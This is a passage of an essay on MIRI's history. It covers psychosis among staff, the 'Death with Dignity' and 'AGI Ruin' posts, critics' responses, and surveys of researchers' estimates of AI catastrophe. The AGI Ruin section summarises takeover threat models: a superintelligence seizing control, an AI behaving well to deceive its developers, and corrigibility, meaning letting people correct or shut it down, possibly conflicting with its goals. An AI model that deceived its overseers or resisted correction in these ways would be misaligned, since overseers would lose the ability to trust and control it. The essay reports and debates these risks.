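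Bloomberg reported that several people in Taylor's circle had similar psychotic episodes, but it drew heavily on her published posts, so it does not independently confirm them. One commenter on the EA Forum post objected that Bloomberg made old problems look current by not dating most of the incidents. The commenter knew of no MIRI researcher who had had a psychotic break in about a decade. That is hard to reconcile with Taylor's account unless the commenter was excluding people who, like her, fell ill after leaving MIRI.

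Many people live and work with the same group and remain well. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of several dysfunctional groups, told Asterisk that people can have very different experiences of the same organization, and that one of the main differences is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. If she is right, savings and outside friends should protect people even in a stressful job.

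### How many cases would we expect by chance?

Some people in any large group will become psychotic, so four hospitalizations may need no special explanation. In the comments on *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor used a lifetime rate of about 3%. At that rate, three cases among former MIRI employees would be expected if MIRI had employed about 100 people. But she pointed out that the cases occurred within a few years of each other, while the 3% is spread over a lifetime.

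An annual rate is a better comparison. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) combined published studies and estimated that about 26.6 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a circle of 500 people would have 0.4 expected cases over three years (500 × 3 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000).

If the circle contains 2,000 people whose risk is three times the average, because they are young and unusually prone to mental illness, the expected number of cases rises to 4.8. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least four cases if each person's illness is independent of everyone else's.

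| People in the circle | Risk | Expected cases in three years | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Average | 0.4 | Less than 0.1% |
| 500 | Triple | 1.2 | 3% |
| 2,000 | Average | 1.6 | 8% |
| 2,000 | Triple | 4.8 | 71% |

Four cases would be far more than expected in the first row and slightly fewer than expected in the last. Nobody has defined the circle well enough to say which row is right. If CFAR's sixty or so early retreats each had 30 guests who came only once, those guests alone would number 1,800. But a larger circle would also include people whose illnesses Taylor never heard about, so we can't enlarge it and still count only the cases she knew. Hospitalization is also not quite the same thing as a first psychotic episode.

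MIRI's own staff are a much smaller group. If MIRI had 60 employees throughout the five years from 2017 to 2021, we would expect only 0.08 cases at the average rate. Taylor and the two former employees she had heard about make three. The chance of at least that many would be less than one in 10,000 at the average rate, and about one in 500 at triple that rate. This is the best statistical argument that something about MIRI or the people it hired raised the risk, but it is weak because two of the three cases are secondhand and people only did the calculation after noticing the cases. Among many thousands of workplaces this size, a few will have a run of illness by chance, and people are more likely to write about those.

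### Why some groups turned inward

Brennan's Asterisk article was mostly about groups that became cultlike, and such groups can do a lot of damage without anyone becoming psychotic. Many academics think the beliefs of abusive groups matter less than isolation, lost sleep and manipulation by a leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, saying the beliefs had been the core of the problem.

Brennan traced this partly to two habits that rationalists admire. They try to "take ideas seriously," which means acting on whatever follows from their beliefs, and they are willing to break ordinary rules in pursuit of a goal. These habits helped some of them respond early to COVID-19, but they are dangerous when the idea is wrong, and more so when people are trusting someone else's reasoning. Taylor told Brennan that some rationalists outsource their thinking too, "but not to the typical authorities."

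Brennan also noticed that the healthier groups spent more time on practical work. At Leverage, the teams that worked on outside projects, such as a cryptocurrency, did better than those that spent ten hours at a time debugging each other. Brennan thought CFAR had sometimes blurred the line between management and therapy but never became as bad as Leverage, partly because it tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each.

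MIRI's secret research is hard to classify by Brennan's standard because it had a subject outside the group's own psychology but got little outside feedback. Brennan's evidence doesn't settle how much the lack of feedback mattered, because most of the groups in the article attracted attention by going wrong. A group that spent all night discussing its members' feelings and then broke up peacefully would be much less likely to appear in the article.

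The Zizians are the most extreme case Brennan discussed. They are a loose group of vegan anarchists who follow the writings of a blogger known as Ziz. According to Taylor, they split from the community around CFAR because they thought it was corrupt, and in 2019 police arrested several of them at a protest against MIRI and CFAR. By 2025, Asterisk had linked the group to six violent deaths. One man was accused of murdering the main witness in a case against several members. Brennan wrote that the accused man seemed to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading her blog.

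Brennan attributed the violence to an unusual version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened. MIRI also researches decision theory, but the Zizians opposed MIRI, so their actions are poor evidence of how its staff lived or what they believed. Brennan warned that any account of the Zizians' inner life was speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

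### Several causes at once

A former colleague of Taylor's, who left MIRI at about the same time and for similar reasons, named four causes in the comments on *Occupational Infohazards* and thought none was enough on its own to explain the crises.

- **Responsibility:** people felt an extreme burden for the far future and believed MIRI was essential to it.
- **Uncertainty:** people they respected had decided that the world would end soon, and made it very hard to check their reasoning.
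- **Psychedelics:** every episode the colleague remembered Taylor having in 2017 and 2018 followed a drug trip that went on too long.
- **Predisposition:** Taylor was more prone to psychosis than most people.

The colleague, who knew Taylor and had criticisms of MIRI, thought that the content of MIRI's research was a distraction from the real causes. Taylor partly agreed, and said the four items covered the vast majority of what had happened. This is about as close as anyone came to a shared explanation. Another commenter objected that "predisposition" explains very little, because it only restates that she became ill. The colleague replied that when one person has a problem and others in very similar situations don't, some of the cause must lie in that person, even if nobody can identify it.

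Each side can be right about the cause it favors if the causes multiply each other's effects. Jongsma's figure implies that an average person has about a 0.08% chance of becoming psychotic over three years. If a predisposition multiplied that risk by five, psychedelics and lost sleep together multiplied it by another five, and extreme stress multiplied it by three, a person with all of these would have about a 6% chance.

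Without the drugs and lost sleep, that chance would fall to 1.2%, preventing four-fifths of the cases among such people. If only the stress were removed, it would fall to 2%, preventing two-thirds of them. Alexander could then truthfully say that most of these people would have stayed well without drugs, and Taylor could say the same about the workplace. The multipliers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever it takes several risks together to make illness likely.

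Separating the explanations would require the same information about people who fell ill and people who didn't. The anonymous staff survey that Salamon had offered to help with could ask about family history, drug use, secret projects, housing, contact with Vassar and when any symptoms began. It should also include people who applied to MIRI or CFAR's programs but never joined, because they probably had similar personalities and beliefs. If they had mental health problems as often as people who joined, selection would be the better explanation. If staff with secret projects did worse than colleagues with similar histories and drug use, Taylor's explanation would gain support.

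Even a perfect survey would reveal little if it measured only psychosis, which is rare. If MIRI's secrecy doubled the risk for 60 employees over five years, the expected number of cases would rise only from 0.08 to 0.16, and most likely nobody would become psychotic either way. The survey would have to cover insomnia, anxiety and depression, which are common enough to compare.

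## 2021–2022: public pessimism and "death with dignity"

In November 2021, weeks after Taylor had criticized MIRI's secrecy, MIRI began publishing long chat logs in which Yudkowsky and Soares explained why they expected humanity to lose. In one of the first, an anonymous participant asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect safety research if he could dictate it. He said he didn't know and saw no "way out through hard work alone." He could suggest only preparing for a miracle, meaning a pleasant surprise that his model of the world had ruled out. He called this "trying to die with more dignity."

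In most of the logs, he argued with people from other organizations. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an EA Forum index, lists Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, among others. Bensinger edited the logs lightly, and MIRI said it had removed nothing of substance except some names.

According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Ngo doubted that the abstractions Yudkowsky relied on, such as recursive self-improvement, applied to real systems as neatly as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's summary, expected AGI to take people by surprise and then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world, whereas Christiano expected a more gradual takeoff. During their last exchange, Yudkowsky posted one result as slight evidence for Christiano's view and another, a program that had reportedly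 learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, as apparently refuting it.

MIRI published its critics at length, which an organization trying to hide disagreement would not have done. But most of those critics worked elsewhere, so we can learn little from the logs about how freely MIRI's own staff disagreed.

### Dignity as log odds

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard." He worried that people who believed this would lose the will to work, since even doubling a near-zero chance of survival would leave it near zero. He suggested that they measure their work by how much it raised the log odds of survival, a gain he called "dignity," rather than by whether they expected it to succeed.

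The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. The base-2 logarithm of the odds expresses them in bits, and each added bit doubles the odds.

| Change in the chance of survival | Change in the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1.01 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 51:49 | 0.06 bits |
| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1 bit |

The first two changes each add one percentage point, so they save the same number of expected lives, but the first earns about 18 times as much dignity. Bits also add up, so seven projects worth one bit each would raise a 1% chance of survival to 56%. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity could mean not dying at all, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

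*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes this as changing one's goal, for people who can't change their psychology and shouldn't change their beliefs just to feel hopeful. One commenter also thought bits would help people with different forecasts talk to each other. Two researchers who start at 1% and 50% could agree that a project is worth one bit, although the first expects it to add one percentage point and the second expects 17.

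Another commenter found a flaw in the measure. Suppose a risky project would leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability, while a safe project would guarantee a 0.5% chance. The risky project gives the better overall chance, 0.55%. But its average log odds correspond to only 0.32%, so a person maximizing average log odds would choose the safe project. The measure can still help people stay motivated, but it is a poor rule for choosing between gambles.

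### Comforting assumptions and desperate acts

Yudkowsky wanted the idea of dignity to prevent two errors. One is planning for a world easier than the real one. A researcher notices that a plan works only if AI progress slows down, and decides to assume it will, because otherwise everyone dies anyway. Then the researcher does the same with the next problem. After three independent assumptions, each 20% likely, the plan applies to a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. Yudkowsky thought a person could reasonably make at most one such assumption, and that people who reasoned this way weren't keeping track of how many they had made.

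The other error is to do something terrible because all seems lost. Yudkowsky's examples were robbing banks for charity and lying to supporters about how much hope there was. He expected such schemes to fail and to destroy the trust people would need if a real chance appeared. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. He admitted that some of his self-proclaimed fans might be less safe to be around, and said he had failed to teach them whatever he knew.

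The comments gave Yudkowsky some reason to worry. One person proposed increasing research output by letting one researcher control an electrode in another's pleasure center, with free access to methamphetamine and LSD. A year later, after Yudkowsky called for an international ban on advanced AI, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* pointed readers to the 2022 post as a warning against extreme acts.

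### Which parts were a joke

The post ended with an imagined reader asking whether it was all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answered "Why, of course!" and then told the reader to decide by working out what was true. Some real readers were also unsure, and Bensinger answered them in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and Yudkowsky's answer to the imagined reader were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though some phrases, such as "0%", were not meant literally. He then went through what people might think the title meant.

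| Possible meaning | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thinks survival is very unlikely and will plan accordingly | True |
| MIRI wants researchers to build their own models, and they can choose a direction without approval from Yudkowsky or Soares | True |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False, judging by a small survey he had run a year earlier |
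| Researchers must think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing the risk | False |
| MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and would stay pessimistic if things improved | False |

This is good evidence that MIRI had no rule requiring staff to be pessimistic. It is weaker evidence that there was no informal pressure, because two of the three people who approved the answers ran the organization or set its direction, and employees who felt pressured might not have told them.

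Bensinger also said the pessimism was less new than it looked. According to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares said in 2014 that there was only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, then lost that hope. Yudkowsky had changed his mind more, since he wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed closer to 50% likely. He had also tried for a while to avoid panicking people, but had decided that this didn't help. So part of the apparently sudden change in belief was a change in what MIRI's leaders were willing to say.

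One reader told Bensinger that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly everyone's research without saying what they should do instead, which left some people feeling "hung out to dry." Bensinger recommended thinking more clearly, resolving major disagreements, trying new approaches to alignment, and building teams that could exploit a miracle if one came. He also objected to holding pessimistic forecasts to a higher standard than optimistic ones. The reader replied that they only wanted to know the reasons for the pessimism. Bensinger hoped to publish a strategy post soon, but MIRI published its next strategy update only in January 2024, when it was already turning toward policy.

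### Did the framing spread despair?

The commenter AI_WAIFU thought that helping humanity die with dignity was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up," and wanted a goal worth winning. Another commenter found it healthy to stop pretending that a plan was going to work. Bensinger loved both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's comment, and advised people to use whichever attitude helped them, because minds differ.

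Jeffrey Ladish proposed a replacement for the phrase "death with dignity" in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs," could still turn the game around, and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish thought this was Yudkowsky's strategy under a better name, since "dying with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients who had accepted death. He wrote that a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had hurt their motivation.

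Several people replied that a Magic player knows what is in the deck, but someone trying to prevent catastrophe may see only one way to do it, take a drastic step toward it, and ruin better chances they hadn't noticed. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but thought too few people were trying to make good plans at all. Another commenter defended dignity as the more sensitive measure, because two plans can both seem to have no chance of working while one is clearly more dignified.

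A leader's despair can also spread through deference. One commenter gave Yudkowsky's post more weight than AI_WAIFU's reply because Yudkowsky had spent years trying to help others work on the problem, which "makes me pay much greater attention to him." Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky "is still some guy who can be wrong about things," and that most people working full-time on alignment were far less pessimistic. The speaker in *Dying Outside Part 2*, written for the community's Secular Solstice celebration, recalled the year when "Eliezer and some other people I really respect" began talking this way. Both the commenter and the speaker treated the person making the forecast as a reason to take it seriously, though neither said they had adopted it out of respect.

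Deference can also make people keep quiet without changing their minds. One person told Yudkowsky that many readers would conclude they "should just shut up because they're not you," even if they thought they had a solution.

Yudkowsky argued in his defense that false cheer would be worse. If good people lied to keep others calm, nobody could rely on what they said, and they couldn't coordinate when it mattered. This is a strong argument for saying what one believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct. *Success without dignity* later argued that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve." If survival is closer to 50% likely, a project worth one bit adds about 17 percentage points, and discouraging someone from attempting it does far more harm than it would if survival were very unlikely.

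### "AGI Ruin"

On June 5, 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why AGI would probably kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but thought that people weren't on course to achieve even this. He did not think alignment was impossible, and wrote that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

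MIRI still makes some of the arguments in the list, including that nobody would survive a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI to learn from it. Yudkowsky also argued that caution and testing wouldn't be enough, roughly as follows.

1. One careful developer isn't enough, because within about two years of the first developer able to destroy the world, there will be five more.
2. Someone therefore has to use an AGI for a "pivotal act" that stops all the others. Yudkowsky's stand-in example was destroying every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI.
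3. An AI that can do this is too dangerous to train by trial and error. Developers have to train it on safer tasks and hope that its good behavior carries over. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over much better than its goals.
4. Developers can't reliably check its goals, because they don't understand its internal workings and it could behave well in order to deceive them.

The last few points were about other researchers. Yudkowsky thought most people in AI safety chose problems on which they could appear to succeed. He had worked out the dangers unprompted, and found it hard to feel hopeful about people who had waited for someone to persuade them. He thought a researcher would have to be able to write such a list from scratch to be his peer.

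This is an unusually strict demand for independent thought, and a founder who only wanted followers would probably not have made it. But it also makes agreement with his own conclusions the test, so a researcher who thought about AI independently and found the problem manageable would seem to have failed.

### Christiano and the DeepMind team

Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), listing 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Yudkowsky had said the previous year that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have such ideas.

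Christiano agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no current alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He also agreed that people who think they are doomed should try to raise the log odds of survival instead of assuming a convenient piece of luck. But he thought Yudkowsky often confused having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn from earlier experiments. Researchers can study deception in weaker systems, for example, and Christiano expected AI to become useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

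Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on MIRI's failures. MIRI had looked for a formula for "corrigibility," meaning that an AI would let people correct it or shut it down, and hadn't found one. Christiano considered this weak evidence that the problem was unworkable, because society had spent very little effort on it and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. He thought that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made claims "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument." He offered to test this by having both of them make predictions.

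Christiano addressed whether anyone else could have written the list by pointing to a report from his own organization. He said it described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's, about half of which were also on Yudkowsky's list. This overlap makes it more likely that those difficulties are real, though the two men had been arguing for years and their views were not independent. It does not support Yudkowsky's confidence that the difficulties would be fatal.

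In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of the team, speaking only for themselves, rated each of Yudkowsky's points.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Christiano | The eight at DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| AI will go well beyond human ability | Agreed | Mostly agreed |
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Agreed | Mostly agreed |
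| Corrigibility conflicts with the pursuit of goals | Doubted that MIRI's failure showed it was unworkable | Mostly agreed |
| The world can't simply decide not to build AGI | Agreed it was difficult, but gave it better odds than Yudkowsky gave survival | Divided |
| Sudden gains in ability will probably break several safeguards at once | Thought he was overconfident about sudden gains | Divided |
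| Someone has to perform a pivotal act | Disagreed | Mostly disagreed |
| Worlds that survive already have a plan | Disagreed | Mostly disagreed |

The ratings make the team look closer to Yudkowsky than it was. People often agreed with a point as stated but disputed how much danger it implied, and the post acknowledged that separate scores for the two would have been better. Several comments described a point as true but misleading. For instance, one respondent accepted that some problems appear only in dangerous situations but thought researchers could safely create similar examples beforehand.

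Selection could have affected these answers too. People who think alignment work at an AI company is hopeless are less likely to work there, just as people who think the danger is remote are less likely to work at MIRI. Krakovna had hoped other groups would run the same survey, but it seems none did.

### "Why privately?!"

One commenter on Christiano's reply had privately listed their own disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out. The commenter compared the two lists and found eleven points on both, including doubts about pivotal acts and about sudden jumps in ability. Because the commenter wrote their list before reading Christiano's, the overlap is better evidence of independent agreement than a comment that simply agreed with him.

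Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He asked whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought something similar had happened among pessimists, which explained why the tone of discussion had shifted so quickly once he was the first to say that everybody was dead. If he was right, pessimism had been more common before he spoke than public statements suggested, and disagreement with him may have been more common afterward than it appeared.

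Another commenter took up the invitation to explain why they disagreed. *AGI Ruin* had made them think alignment was easier, because they had expected a gloomy post from Yudkowsky and were relieved that he hadn't found any fundamentally new obstacles.

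## 2021–2026: how far MIRI researchers differed

The only published figures on MIRI researchers' estimates of the danger from AI come from a survey Bensinger ran a year before *AGI Ruin*. Public arguments could not show how many people at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's pessimism.

### Five answers

In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. The recipients included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, FHI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He published the 44 replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

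The second question asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended." The median answer was 30%. The median was 20% for the first question, which asked about the same loss caused by too little technical safety research.

Bensinger asked 17 people who worked at MIRI, and five respondents said they worked there. He later gave those five people's answers to the second question as 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

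All five MIRI researchers were far above the overall median. If MIRI's researchers had been no different from everyone else, five picked at random would all have been above the median only about 3% of the time. But they also disagreed with one another. The most hopeful gave a 34% chance of avoiding this kind of failure, and the least hopeful gave 2%.

Answers from the other twelve could have greatly changed this result. If they had all said 20%, the average for all 17 would have been 38%. If they had all said 90%, it would have been 87%. Some of them may have replied, because 17 respondents did not name an employer.

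The five were also volunteers answering a colleague. Bensinger removed names before publishing, so at least some respondents had told him who they were. He warned that people might have given higher answers because they knew he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high.

The question also covered more than extinction, since even a pleasant future could fall far short of what was possible. One respondent who answered 50% said a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. Another, who answered 96%, might have said 85% if the question had excluded disasters caused by developers who didn't care what their AI would do.

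In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organizations would put more than a 10% chance on a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organizations (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that the result also cast some doubt on his prediction.

### Other groups at the time

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke et al., 2021) reported on a similar survey from August 2020, which 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers answered. Sam Clarke later gave the survey's overall figures for the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

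| Group | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2021 | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Other named employers, 2021 | 22 | 26% | 28% |
| No employer given, 2021 | 17 | 35% | 45% |
| Everyone, 2021 | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| Clarke's survey, 2020 | 75 | 10% | 23% |

Clarke's question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so it should have produced higher answers than Bensinger's, but the answers were lower. MIRI's five replies can't explain this, because people at other named employers also gave higher answers in 2021. Bensinger suspected that the format was responsible. Clarke's respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make a low answer seem normal. Format is less likely to explain the gap between MIRI and the other employers, since they all answered the same question.

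In the scenario closest to MIRI's early arguments, a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world. Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of their respondents thought this less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

MIRI's fall 2023 poll on when AGI would arrive covered most of its researchers, so it is less vulnerable to self-selection. One answer of 52 years accounts for much of the gap between the median (9 years) and the mean (14.6 years). MIRI didn't say how many people took part, but if there were ten, the other nine would have averaged 10.4 years.

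Other forecasters expected AGI to take longer. In 2022, one forecasting group estimated a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In a survey of AI experts from about the same time as MIRI's poll, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate every human job by 2116, although that is a higher bar than AGI. AI progress since then has made the shorter forecasts look better.

MIRI has published no newer poll of its staff, and Bensinger described his survey as a one-off. Evidence from later years comes from what individual researchers chose to write.

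### Named disagreements

By January 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares both thought that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human minds first, for example by making digital copies of them, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. MIRI reported this in a footnote to its strategy update, where it also wrote that its staff had "different levels of hope" about technical research. A commenter on the update who referred to MIRI as "we" said that some colleagues were "much more optimistic" than Soares. The commenter added that Yudkowsky had flatly called alignment extremely difficult but that Soares, as far as they knew, never had.

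Soares is still very pessimistic. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

Evan Hubinger, who did public research at MIRI, now leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he backed a colleague who had resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

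Soares's and Hubinger's figures both cover roughly the next ten years, so they are easier to compare than most. But "over 10%" and "better than even" are both minimums, so the gap between their actual estimates could be large or small. Hubinger's figure would be alarming in almost any other field, yet he chose to work on the problem inside a company that builds advanced AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher, disagreed with most of his colleagues about timing. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%, with a median of about 2075. He thought AGI would need several more deep ideas about intelligence, and that adding researchers would do little to speed up their discovery because each idea builds on the last. Yet he wrote, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." A very long timeline therefore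 doesn't imply hope about alignment, and the person who answered 52 years in MIRI's poll was not necessarily less worried than the others.

Benson-Tilsen distrusted his own numbers and worried that publishing them would encourage people to copy one another. He thought many people were deferring heavily to others, even to their "actions and vibes." He also suspected that the community had fused the belief that AGI was coming soon with the motivation to work together against the danger, so that someone who doubted the forecast could seem to doubt the cause.

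Abram Demski had worked on MIRI's Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of reasoning agents. In 2025, he debated Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski put the chance of a rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%, partly because AI companies had already changed their training methods twice in a few years and he expected them to get past the next obstacle too. Benson-Tilsen replied that AI was performing more and more tasks, but that nobody had justified the leap from this to AI that could come up with truly new ideas.

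Demski also wrote that his forecasts had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. He expected superintelligence in decades after talking with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, but in less than ten years after talking with Daniel Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. He wanted the debate partly to find out whether he could defend his current view or would change it again.

This is the clearest first-person account of socialization by anyone who worked at MIRI. It also shows that socialization doesn't always lead to agreement, since Demski's friends disagreed and he heard good arguments from both sides. If he had known only the second pair, he might have held a short forecast for years and believed he had reached it alone.

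Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy were hopeful enough about mathematical research to keep doing it, but neither seems to have published a probability of catastrophe. Introducing an interview with Kosoy, Will Petillo described her as an independent researcher partly supported by MIRI and said the interview would explain why safe AI needs more theoretical work. That suggests more hope than Yudkowsky and Soares had, but we can't tell how much more, because someone who expects to fail may still think theory is the best remaining option.

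### Who left, and what they said afterward

Demski and Garrabrant lost their jobs at MIRI when it parted with the Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group with MIRI handling its finances, but decided against both. They praised the team's work as a true attempt at one of humanity's most crucial problems.

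In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. The decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and still had no funding.

This selection differed from the kind in Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling, where frustrated doubters quit. MIRI's leaders lost hope in a line of research and stopped employing the people who worked on it. An organization has good reason to do that if it thinks the research will fail. But the people most willing to bet on mathematical alignment research were then no longer on the staff, so average optimism about such work at MIRI probably fell without anyone changing their mind.

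Former employees can speak more freely, so their later statements help show whether pressure inside MIRI shaped the views they expressed there. If people had only pretended to be worried, or had picked up the worry from colleagues, some of them would probably sound much calmer after a few years elsewhere. Hubinger still thinks extinction within a decade is a serious possibility. Demski came to expect superintelligence sooner than he had before. Taylor, who left in 2017, published her doubts about short timelines, but she already had them while at MIRI.

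This is weak evidence against the idea that MIRI's staff were hiding widespread disbelief in the danger, because we mostly hear from former employees who still work on AI or write about it. Any who decided the danger was remote might have taken ordinary programming jobs and never mentioned it again. None of these people published a probability of catastrophe both before and after working at MIRI, so we can't tell whether their estimates changed. Former employees may also be suspected of speaking for their new employers. Axios reported that some people took Hubinger's warning as fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

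### How a divided staff can have one public voice

MIRI could have sounded uniform even if it had never silenced anyone, because its leaders write most of what the public reads from it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book, and they wrote the post marking its first anniversary in September 2026 with Duncan Sabien. A researcher who thinks the danger is 70% and works on mathematics has no particular reason to write a competing book.

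Joint documents also leave out disagreements. The MIRI researchers who answered 66% and 98% in 2021 could both honestly sign a statement that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe and that governments should stop it, and readers would not learn how far apart their estimates were. Three of the five answers in 2021 were well below the research leadership's figure in *The Problem*, though they answered a different question and came before several more years of AI progress.

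A public campaign strengthens this effect. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that only "the full unvarnished message" would motivate the drastic action it wanted, and that it valued its reputation for having "a clear and uncomplicated agenda." An organization can be candid about its leaders' views and still leave out how much their colleagues differ, and a busy policymaker would probably not ask. However, MIRI did publish Lisa Thiergart's dissent from its strategy that year.

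### Yudkowsky's case against P(doom)

Yudkowsky thinks people should stop using the term P(doom), even though asking everyone for a P(doom) is the most obvious way to measure these differences. He had spent two decades telling people not to trade made-up timelines at parties, and complained that they had switched to trading P(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* (2025) reproduces his five objections.

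- The chance of doom depends on what people do, so the number should be tied to a particular course of action.
- People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of what will happen.
- The numbers are rough, and forcing intuitions into them may distort a person's thinking.
- Most people lack the training to give a meaningful probability.
- The number works socially as "some weird astrological sign," which makes it harder to think about the facts without pressure.

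The second objection is a serious problem for anyone studying MIRI. Suppose one researcher thinks that governments have a 10% chance of stopping superintelligence and that everyone will die if they fail. Another thinks that governments will certainly fail, but that alignment has a 10% chance of working. Both would give a P(doom) of 90% in a survey like Bensinger's, even though the first should campaign for a ban and the second should do alignment research.

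After Hubinger's statement, Gold (2026) objected for a different reason in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. He argued that a probability from an expert implies expertise that nobody has, because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

Several commenters on the 2025 post defended giving numerical estimates. One thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate of the chance of an AI takeover when discussing the risk, especially for someone with views as strong as Yudkowsky's. Another asked why the harm outweighed the benefits, such as being able to check whether a person's estimates are consistent. A third disliked P(doom) because people with high numbers often say to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa. The commenter called this "explicitly endorsed evaporative cooling," which recalls Yudkowsky's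 own essay on groups.

One reader blamed Yudkowsky for the fashion, because "Death with Dignity" had described success in terms of remote log odds. He answered that the post was about changing the odds and never gave an absolute number. But a journalist recalled in 2025 that, when they first met, Yudkowsky put the journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%.

Yudkowsky suggested asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This would separate people who want a worldwide ban from people who would settle for safety tests. But the researchers whose estimates were 66% and 98% might both answer that governments should halt the development of superintelligence, and their answers would not show their large disagreement about the odds. If MIRI's staff answered only this question, they could look more united than they did in 2021 even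 if their views were no closer.

The post's author proposed asking separately how likely doom is if people build superintelligence soon with present methods, and how likely it is overall. The first answer would show how hard a researcher thinks alignment is, and comparing it with the second would show how much they hope people will choose a safer course. In 2023 Bensinger had made a chart that divided people's views much more finely, but the author thought it too complex to use except in an occasional, high-effort survey.

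## 2023–2026: the turn to public advocacy

In 2023 MIRI stopped treating alignment research as its main work and began trying to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. A campaign needs different staff and donors from a research institute, and its leaders have more to lose by changing their minds in public. So the new strategy, which could have come from MIRI's beliefs, could also have started to shape them.

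### A year of public attention

MIRI's leaders began the year with little faith in any plan. In a statement MIRI published that October, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, hadn't seen many hopeful paths.

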